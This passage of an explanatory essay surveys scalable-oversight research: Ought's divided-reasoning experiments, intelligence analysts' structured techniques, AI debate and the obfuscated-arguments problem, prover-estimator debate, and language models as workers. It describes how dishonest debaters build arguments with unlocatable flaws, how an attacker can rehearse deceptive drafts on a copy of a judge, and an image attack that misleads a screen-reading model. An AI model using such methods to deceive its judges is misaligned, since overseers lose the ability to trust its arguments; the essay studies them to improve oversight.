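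The second expert knew all this but couldn't easily convey it, because rebuttals had to be quotations of at most 200 characters and the relevant remarks were spread through a review that could be 5,000 characters long. The expert wasn't allowed to simply write "one of them has finished college". Ought suggested letting people write rebuttals in their own words, but hadn't tried it.

In eight of the nine cases, the judges overlooked something that was missing. In one case, the main claim was that the critic was glad a film's *political statement* had reached the world despite China's ban. The smaller claims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and the critic's pleasure that it was spreading. Together they sound like the main claim, but there is no smaller claim that the politics was the reason for the critic's pleasure. The critic was actually glad that people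 would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because no sentence in the review describes it.

This error resembles the one Dai worried dividing tasks could cause. In both, each smaller claim may be true, and the fault lies in how the claims combine. Ought showed one set of judges how the claims combined, but they still missed the fault.

The method also rejected true claims when the evidence was indirect. In one review, Ebert described a woman named Ruth who puts up with a racist at work, a driver belching smoke in front of her and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole conveys that he likes the film, but he never says so in any single sentence, and a few short quotations can hardly reproduce the effect. Such problems contributed to six of the twelve mistaken rejections, and the experts' mistakes in choosing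 claims and quotations contributed to eight.

Ought called the experiment exploratory and listed many of its weaknesses. The person who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it and knew what the experiment was for. Ought also told its experts to choose claims that suited short arguments. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, though Ought asked about this and excluded their answers when they said it had affected them.

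The experiment left out important parts of meta-execution. The people who divided the arguments had read everything, whereas Worker 3 had to plan a division without opening the contractor's phrases. The judges therefore did only the last part of the procedure.

The experiment also had no capable opponent. The experts argued for 25 false claims and chose the quotations that best supported them, so the judges faced some deliberate deception. But Ought noted that untrained experts might be worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make the judges look better than they were. An AI system could test thousands of arguments on a model of the judges and submit only the most convincing.

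### Doing the work in pieces

The judges received arguments that somebody else had already divided, but in late 2018 Ought also had people divide the work themselves. It ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In nearly all the sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A participant usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question and could pass sub-questions to others.

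A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so the participants finished only a few. They also felt rushed, and Ought concluded that limiting how much text people could read and write would be better than limiting their time. It was confident that, with more practice and time, the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably. Overall, it thought the approach seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it expected that these sessions hadn't yet reached the difficult part.

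Mechanical work divides much more easily. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested a program that saves people's answers and reuses them. He worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that can express any computation. The program then had enough saved steps to evaluate every later expression by itself. In a reading question, hardly any two steps are alike, so reusing answers would presumably save much less work.

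### A bug that forty-one people missed

In Ought's other experiment that autumn, people could divide problems however they liked. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a game in which a programmer works on a puzzle for ten minutes, then leaves the code and some notes for a stranger, who continues for another ten. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and programming. An easy example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

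The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and the relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each. Some puzzles had many more players than others, though, and 15 had five or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to tell how many failures were caused by dividing the work.

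The longest relay had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. They made a lot of progress, but the program had a mistake in a single line, which was supposed to track the digits a number had already used but failed to mark the first one. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Nobody could understand both the puzzle and the program well enough in ten minutes to find it.

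The players were independent readers who were new to the work, which usually helps catch errors. They all missed the bug because the time limit gave them the same blind spot. An attacker planting the line would have needed to know only that each player had ten minutes.

One player described opening a ten-page document that took the full ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often required understanding the whole puzzle. Players began to mark which notes the next person could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. Ought also recommended writing tests for each part of a program so that later players could rely on it without reading it, but Ana's workers could hardly write such a test for a moral claim.

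Goldhaber said afterwards that the game showed little about whether people can solve problems this way, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. Christiano could add that his scheme relies on far larger groups, which would also save and reuse their methods. Still, nobody has shown a group of people solving something hard under these restrictions. Ought's *Factored Cognition* page lists no experiment with human participants after the one on film reviews. Its two newest entries, from 2022, help programmers divide work among language models.

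### A procedure for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have spent decades writing instructions for careful reasoning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, reviewers blamed errors in intelligence analysis, and a 2004 law required American agencies to use *structured analytic techniques*, which are explicit procedures for weighing evidence. Britain and other countries introduced similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, report that agencies had adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, with little testing. Two of the three had worked with intelligence professionals and repeatedly encountered the attitude that there was nothing to lose by using the techniques.

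The *analysis of competing hypotheses*, developed by Richards Heuer, is one of the best-known explicit procedures. An analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She writes a number in each cell, from −2 if the evidence is highly inconsistent with the explanation to +2 if it is highly consistent. She removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations. Then she adds up only the negative numbers in each column and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The procedure is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

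Ignoring the positive numbers can have odd results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation (+2 each) and a fifth counts strongly against it (−2). The procedure ranks this explanation below one that has almost no support but only one piece of evidence mildly against it (−1).

The instructions are also imprecise in just the way Dai feared. They don't define "consistent", which could mean that the evidence would be likely if the explanation were true, that the explanation is likely given the evidence, or merely that the two seem to go together. They also don't say where "inconsistent" ends and "highly inconsistent" begins. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against explanation A and that three count more heavily against B. All three give A a total of −5, but they give B −6, −5 or −3, depending on how readily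 they write −2 rather than −1. So the first prefers A, the second can't choose and the third prefers B.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the procedure on fifty British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. A randomly chosen half took their agency's half-day training in the procedure before the test and were told to use it. The other half took the training afterwards.

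The analysts read about a man captured in a fictional region with four tribes, and had to say how likely he was to belong to each. They knew how large the tribes were and how common each of twelve features, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. They also knew which of these features the man had. If the features are independent of one another within each tribe, a standard calculation gives a 46% chance that he is a Conda, 31% that he is a Dengo, 15% that he is a Bango and 8% that he is an Acanda.

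The trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained analysts. This difference could easily be due to chance. Numbers picked at random would have been off by 33. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 177% on average for the trained analysts and 154% for the untrained ones.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written notes from the same experiment to see what they had actually done. Totals below 25 in the table include only the analysts whose notes made the comparison possible.

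| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence by the same standard throughout | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
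| Named the likeliest tribe correctly | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Trained analysts overlooked less evidence, and their ratings of how useful each feature was came much closer to the mathematical answer, but their conclusions were no more accurate. Untrained analysts who judged usefulness well also tended to give better probabilities, but there was almost no such connection in the trained group. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggested that the table directs attention to one row of evidence at a time and leaves the analyst with only a crude rule for combining the rows.

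The analysts probably made worse judgments because they neglected the tribes' sizes. The man fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda on the twelve features alone. But only one person in twenty is an Acanda, so an analyst who considers only the features will choose the least likely tribe. The technique has no step for background information, and an analyst who focuses on completing the steps may not think of it. A worker who has only a small piece of an argument could easily make the same mistake.

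Most of the 25 trained analysts also didn't follow the instructions. The technique requires analysts to rely solely on the evidence against each tribe, but only five did. Another 19 counted the evidence on both sides, which is a more sensible method. Nine stated a conclusion that didn't match their own table. The agencies don't always follow the technique either. A British Ministry of Defence handbook uses the same name for a different procedure, in which analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation and add up all the scores.

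The result therefore applies to people who have had half a day's training and partly follow a procedure, which may be the usual situation at work. It doesn't show how well the procedure would do if people followed it exactly. Everyone also worked on the same puzzle, and defenders of the technique can object that intelligence work rarely involves such neat percentages. However, Dhami and colleagues expected the technique to do worse on messier problems, because this puzzle supplied everything its steps call for.

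Other tests haven't been much more favourable. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 24 people. The technique reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among those with some, partly because the experienced people showed less bias to begin with. In a later experiment, the version that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also found no support for the claim that the technique improves people's probability judgments.

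### Averaging several answers

Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic after the analysts had finished. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all fifty analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

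Combining independent judgments seems to work much better than training the individuals, but part of the gain arises because averaging scattered answers tends to pull them towards the middle. Here the middle was fairly accurate. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points, and the analysts on average did worse than that even after the adjustment. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced their error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did.

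Averaging more analysts' estimates also brought the four tribes closer to the right order, from most to least likely, which averaging random numbers did not do. The individual analysts had evidently picked up a little information about which tribe was likelier, and averaging revealed it by cancelling some of the noise.

Ought's judges also disagreed a lot, but they shared a tendency to believe what they read, which averaging their judgments would have preserved. Ana would therefore need to know something about her advisers' mistakes before choosing between an average and a veto.

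### Lighter instructions

The untrained analysts also had some guidance, because their answer sheet asked them to consider how likely each explanation was, say which evidence was most informative and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. So the experiment compared a long procedure with a short one, and the analysts who used the short one did at least as well.

American intelligence agencies had meanwhile begun looking for better methods. IARPA, which funds research for them, set up a programme called *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*, planned to run for four and a half years from September 2016. It combined structured techniques with software that lets people in different places assess evidence and challenge one another's assumptions. One team had groups of analysts represent an argument as a network of probabilities and work towards a shared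 estimate.

Another CREATE team tested which techniques helped people reason well. *User-centered design and experimentation to develop effective software for evidence-based reasoning* (2018) reports that a light structure appeared to work better than a rigid one. This fits the experiment with the four tribes, and it suggests that meta-execution, which is about as rigid as a procedure for people can be, may work less well than a looser procedure. The team's software also encouraged people to look at one another's reasoning, while meta-execution hides as much of it as possible. However, CREATE's teams were trying to make analysis more accurate and did not need to protect analysts from the text they were reading. A rigid procedure might be worth some loss of accuracy if it gave that protection.

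Some short instructions and training have reduced particular biases. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people became less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had supported the opposite conclusion. In another experiment, people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and let them practise avoiding it. They were better at avoiding it for at least two months. But psychologists already knew about these biases, and Dai's objection concerns undiscovered ones.

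### When somebody knows the procedure

The analysts in the tribe puzzle could rely on everything the man said because he had taken a truth serum, but real analysts have to allow for lies. In the Cabinet Office experiment, the possibility of deception influenced people's judgments of credibility more than anything else. But the experiments on structured techniques tested people's ordinary biases, and none is known to have included an opponent who had studied the procedure and planned around it.

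Such an opponent might not have to lie. Suppose the water pressure in Mill Street has dropped, and Ana uses the analysis of competing hypotheses to find out why. Either the contractor damaged the main or the residents are using more water. The meters show no increase in use, which is highly inconsistent with the second explanation and scores −2. The contractor knows how Ana will add up the scores, so he sends her three true observations: nobody has seen a puddle, his foreman heard nothing break, and the pressure fell on the crew's day off. Each is only mildly inconsistent with a damaged main and scores −1.

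The damaged-main explanation now has a total of −3 and the thirsty-residents explanation has −2, so the procedure clears the contractor. Ana can't remove his observations as useless, because each of them fits one explanation better than the other. Without a procedure, she might have looked at the meters and gone to inspect the pipe.

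## False arguments in which no step looks wrong

The contractor who cleared himself with three true observations knew what he was hiding, but an argument can also contain a flaw that its own author can't find. *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments when people debated physics problems. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and said they had no fix for it.

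### How a debate should expose a mistake

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another claims that one of the functions returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing what it does step by step. The second then disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code, and eventually they disagree about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look up the version without understanding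 the program.

The judge may therefore have to read very little, provided someone directs her to the right parts. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and concludes that a small number can be enough even for complex tasks.

*Writeup* describes the debates between people that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in 2019. By 2020 the debates had a fixed format. In each round, both debaters state their claims and may object to the other's, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater who wants to continue gives up a small part of his score, which stops him from raising the same question forever.

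Other rules prevent particular tricks. If a debater's claims are all true but don't support his answer, his opponent can make that the subject of the next round. Ought's judges missed this kind of fault in the review of the film that China had banned. Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change the meaning of a word halfway through. Debaters who give probabilities need a careful scoring rule. If something has a 98% chance of being true and a debater claims 99.99%, he will look better than his honest opponent 98 times in 100. The team therefore scored how much the evidence favoured each debater instead of counting wins.

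All these rules assume that the honest debater knows which claim to attack.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but no known method can find those factors in a reasonable time. To argue that it has no factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. If she guesses, he divides the range again, and she will almost certainly end up disputing a small range that contains no factor.

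She can present a proof that the quick test works. He can then say, as she did, that he is sure the argument contains a mistake but can't tell where. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because she might convince the judge that mistakes in her proof would be much easier to find than factors of a huge number. If so, his failure to find a mistake would count in her favour.

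Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference in the physics arguments. Someone making one of these arguments starts with an answer he has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer, and then defends each of these in the same way. He ends up either defending something true or having collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. At every early stage, the flaw could be in either half of the argument, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every claim.

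The recipe has an exact version in formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose the contractor wants to defend a false statement F. He picks a statement A that nobody can settle and claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, and he doesn't know which. To defend either of them, which we can call X, he picks another unsettled statement B and makes two new claims:

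- If B, then X.
- If "if B, then X" is true, then X is true.

If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one is false. A judge who can tell whether any given step is true has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw by checking one step at random. Checking 100 steps gives her a 10% chance, and she must check 950 to have a 95% chance.

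If the judge can only estimate how likely each of the 1,000 steps is to be true, 99.9% is a reasonable estimate for every one, so she has no step to reject. She could instead multiply the estimates and reject any argument that comes out below 50%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she would reject this argument. But she would also reject a sound argument of the same length if she were 99.9% sure of each step. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, she would have to be about 99.995% sure of each step.

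Honest arguments do get this long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two arguments from their physics debates, and each already had about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the claims at the bottom differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

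Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. If the critic knows that exactly one of 1,000 steps is false but not which one, each step is 99.9% likely to be true, but the chance that all of them are true is zero. If the steps all rest on one assumption, so that they are either all true or all false, and each is 99.9% likely, then the whole argument is also 99.9% likely. So when each step is 99.9% likely, the whole argument could have any probability from zero to 99.9%.

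### Honest workers and a wrong verdict

Ana is right to be 99.9% sure of each step, and nobody in this example has a security hole. Copies of her would agree, so a vote wouldn't change the verdict. Giving the most suspicious judge a veto worked best for Ought, but it doesn't help when nobody has a reason to suspect one step more than another. Any procedure that approves an argument because each part seems fine can therefore approve a false one, even if all its workers are honest and competent.

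Meta-execution could handle 1,000 steps if its workers could settle each one. At thirty seconds a step, that would take about eight hours. But Christiano proposed amplification for problems too large to work through in full, and at the same rate a billion steps would take one person about 950 years without a break. Distillation avoids this work, but if an argument depends on questions the distilled model can't answer, the model can only guess, and each guess may look reasonable.

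Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if checking its steps at random would reveal any flaw. The argument must therefore be short enough, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are false. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

An expert may be in a similar position even when she is right. She can often be 90% sure of an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years, yet be unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check. If she has to write one for a debate, it may be so long and so unlike her own thinking that she couldn't find a mistake in it. A judge therefore can't distrust an argument just because its author reached the conclusion another way.

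One reply is to write out the whole argument and check all of it. This works if the argument is short enough, but it gives up the hope of using debate to establish a conclusion by checking only a small part of an enormous argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier protocol that takes this approach. In their programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

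The honest debater could also try to show that her opponent's whole approach is suspicious. She may be right, but if her reason is an intuition from seeing many similar problems, she may not be able to convey it to the judge.

Obfuscated arguments may also be rare outside physics and number theory. Making one requires many relevant claims that neither side can settle, and nobody has shown that every subject has enough of them.

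### A critic who only gives odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the critic has to do. In *prover-estimator debate*, one AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability but doesn't have to say which are false. The prover picks one claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further in the next round.

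The estimator then gives probabilities for the new pieces. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the estimator gave before, the prover wins points from the estimator if it predicted the direction of the change, and loses points to the estimator if it didn't. In the last round, the human judge answers the one small question that remains, and her answer replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

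Suppose the estimator correctly classifies the 1,000-step argument as false and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover picks a step and claims that this probability is too low. The judge finds the step true 999 times in 1,000, and the prover gains 0.001 points each time. Once in 1,000 she finds it false, and the prover loses 0.999 points. On average, the prover gains nothing from obfuscation, though neither system ever finds the flaw.

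The theorem uses four quantities. Each claim breaks down into q pieces, the debate goes d levels deep, n is the length of the question, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) limits how sensitive an answer may be to mistakes in its pieces. The theorem has two parts:

- **Honest provers can win.** Suppose a prover knows the answer to every question in its breakdown, and the breakdown is stable, each on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then it has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average on all but 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does.
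- **Dishonest provers earn less.** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is an error that can be as small as one likes. The estimator's size grows in proportion to q2³ᵠnd²/η², counting each use of the prover as one operation.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can earn at least 1/256 of a point per debate. One that is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.8/256 plus η against a good estimator. As long as η is much smaller than the gap between 1/256 and 0.8/256, about 1/1,280, training the prover to earn more points should favour correct answers.

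A breakdown is *stable* if small doubts about its pieces can't add up to a large doubt about the answer. More exactly, if each piece has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the answer has at most a chance ρε of changing. Suppose the contractor claims that most of 90 comparable cities had fewer bursts after replacing their pipes, and cites 60 of them. If most of the cities did not have fewer bursts, at least 15 of his 60 reports, or a quarter, must be false, so ρ is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, a single false step overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

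The second part of the theorem doesn't assume stability, so the protocol limits the rewards for dishonesty even when an argument is fragile. But an honest prover with only fragile arguments may lose.

The protocol requires very little work from the human judge, but its proof relies on strong assumptions about her. It models her as an *oracle* that gives one fixed answer to any question small enough for her, and that answer counts as the truth. If she has a security hole, the theorem still holds, and the systems learn to give whatever answers follow from her mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human errors as a problem for future protocols. Their theorem therefore addresses flaws that honest judges can't locate, but not Dai's worry about the judges themselves.

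### The price of stability

The main theorem in an early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who joined later found and corrected the error. The corrected proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a training procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires knowing the correct answers. The estimator's size also grows very quickly with the number of pieces. With ten pieces, the factor 2³ᵠ alone is about a billion. The guarantee concerns average earnings over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.

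Someone who had run the earlier human debates admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. They thought the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge who only wants to avoid being fooled can reject everything that might be obfuscated.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The defender breaks down its claim and says which pieces are true. The critic can win immediately by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise the critic picks a piece at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that piece.

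If the contractor cites 60 cities out of 90 and his conclusion is false, a random check has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report, and ten checks will find one about 94% of the time. If he cites 50 cities out of 99, one false report could overturn his majority, and a random check might have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. Under this protocol he would lose because his margin is so narrow.

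With ρ = 4 and three levels, the critic has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each debate, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 pieces, checking everything would require settling 970,299 questions. The critic doesn't need to know which piece is false, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn whether a step is true is to ask a person. Suppose a judge and an honest AI helper want to be right 95% of the time about the 1,000-step argument, whether or not it contains a flaw. By Li and colleagues' formula, the judge and helper have to ask about at least 900 steps between them. A better protocol would need some other source of knowledge about the steps, such as a helper who understands the subject well enough to see where the mistake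 must be.

The researchers defend the restriction by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on many vague judgments all being exactly right. This seems reasonable for evidence about burst pipes, where Ana can ask for evidence from more cities. It is less convincing for long chains of reasoning, which may have no version that still holds if some judgments are slightly off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical steps could be checked by computer in Lean, with debate used for the less precise claims.

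Many moral arguments are fragile but short. The argument about residents five hundred years from now rests on a couple of premises, so Ana can examine them all. Her difficulty is deciding whether they are true, which both protocols assume she can do.

### Human judges in debate experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see, and could show her verified quotations from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in this setting, but that debate had not made judges more accurate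 in earlier experiments with short debates and without full access to the text.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. Debate between AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro and colleagues collected judgments from 507 people about scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, then chose again after the exchange. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

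| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. The people in the second row started well below the 50% that guessing would give. If that was partly bad luck, they would probably have improved somewhat on a second attempt anyway. Group discussion after the debate did not help (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

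People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the answers. Even this group fell short of the 90% that Barnes and her colleagues wanted from their judges.

Debate therefore seems to help people somewhat, and more reliably than a single persuasive adviser does, but the advantage may shrink as the systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests by Engels and colleagues that compared four methods of oversight. Debate worked best at a fixed gap in ability, but all four methods worked less often as the system under oversight became stronger.

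None of these experiments with human judges is known to have tested obfuscated arguments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each debater had at most 300 words, which is too few to lay out even the 30 claims in one of the unfinished physics arguments. Nobody had trained the systems to win, either.

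## Emulated people and language models as the workers

A person can judge an argument with a fresh mind only once, because on a second reading she remembers what she thought the first time. Christiano's procedure assumes a digital worker that can be copied, paused and returned to an earlier state, so the system could show the same argument to a thousand copies who have never seen it.

Ana's digital copies would never be tired, because the system could start each one from a snapshot taken on a good morning. They also wouldn't remember earlier conversations, so a contractor couldn't wear them down over several weeks or win their trust with ten honest reports before sending a dishonest one.

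With copies of one person, researchers could test whether a bad argument fools that person every time, which is impossible with living participants. If 900 of 1,000 copies accept the argument, the researchers have found a weakness in the person's judgment. If 3,000 copies all reject it, they can be about 95% confident that it fools fewer than one copy in a thousand. The copies' thinking has to vary a little at random, because 3,000 identical runs would be no more informative than one. The test covers only that argument, and somebody has to know already that the argument is bad.

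Resetting the copies also has a drawback. After a contractor has cheated the living Ana, she reads his next report with suspicion. A fresh copy of her doesn't, unless somebody leaves it a note about him, and he can try to influence what goes into the notes.

### An attacker's rehearsal

Suppose one in 100,000 of the contractor's drafts would fool Ana every time. If he sends them to the living Ana, she will probably stop reading after the third. With a copy of her, he can try 300,000 drafts, resetting the copy after each, and have a 95% chance of finding one that works. That draft will work on every copy in the tree. Dezfouli and colleagues' program was trained in much the same way, through hundreds of thousands of games against simulated people before it played against a real one.

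The city can also practise on the worker and may find some weaknesses before the contractor does, but he needs only one that the city missed. The city could at least keep a copy of Ana out of his reach, but anybody can buy access to many of the leading language models, so he may be able to practise on the same model that will read his report.

### Which of these workers exist

A *brain emulation* would be a computer simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person does. It would fit Christiano's description of HCH best, but an emulation of Ana would have all of her security holes. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If an emulation were conscious, creating and erasing thousands of copies a day would be a serious moral problem.

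Engineers can already train a language model to imitate one person from her letters and decisions. The model may sound like her, but that is weak evidence that it would judge an unfamiliar argument as she would. It may pick up some of her weaknesses and, in training, acquire others she doesn't have.

A general language model doesn't imitate anyone in particular. It is the only one of these workers that researchers have used for divided work on a large scale, and its weaknesses can be quite unlike a person's. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), researchers altered the pixels of advertising banners so that a model reading the screen reported the wrong place to click. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models. So Ana can't assume that an argument is safe for her because it doesn't fool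 a model, or that whatever fools her will also fool a model. Nobody has established how much the weaknesses of people and models overlap.

### Dividing research questions among models

In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification on algorithmic problems. A model learned to solve hard problems from combinations of its own answers to easier ones, with no outside measure of success. A simple program divided the problems in place of a person, so the experiment tested the training method but not how well people can divide problems.

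Ought later moved to questions about research papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how its developers started with a simple division, such as finding the relevant section of a paper and then answering from that section. They compared the answers with known correct ones, traced each mistake to the step that caused it, and divided or rewrote that step. Accuracy on papers they had set aside for testing rose on all three tasks:

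| Task | Simpler baseline | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants kept to their treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Dividing the work clearly helped, mostly because the models of the time handled long texts poorly. But people designed the divisions after reading the material, and they always had the right answers to check against, which Ana wouldn't have for a moral argument.

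Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding that resembles the trouble Ought's human judges had with film reviews. Even when models had answered every part of a question correctly, they got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to ask themselves follow-up questions, reduced that rate.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading language models working alone had managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

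In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to a small, cheap model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call. The system collected answers for each step until one led every other by three votes, and it solved the whole puzzle without an error.

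Suppose each answer is right with probability p, the wrong answers all agree with one another, and the system waits for a lead of k votes. The chance that the right answer wins is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake.

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
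| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 98% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step. This is encouraging for meta-execution, which would also need huge numbers of small steps.

The formula assumes that errors occur at random. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running their model twice on 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. About one in ten very long answers was wrong, so the system discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again. This removed many of the cases in which two answers to the same step were both wrong.

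If a step misleads the model more than half the time, requiring a bigger lead before accepting an answer makes an error more likely. An attacker would need only one such step in a million, and the puzzle didn't test for this because it involved no attacker.

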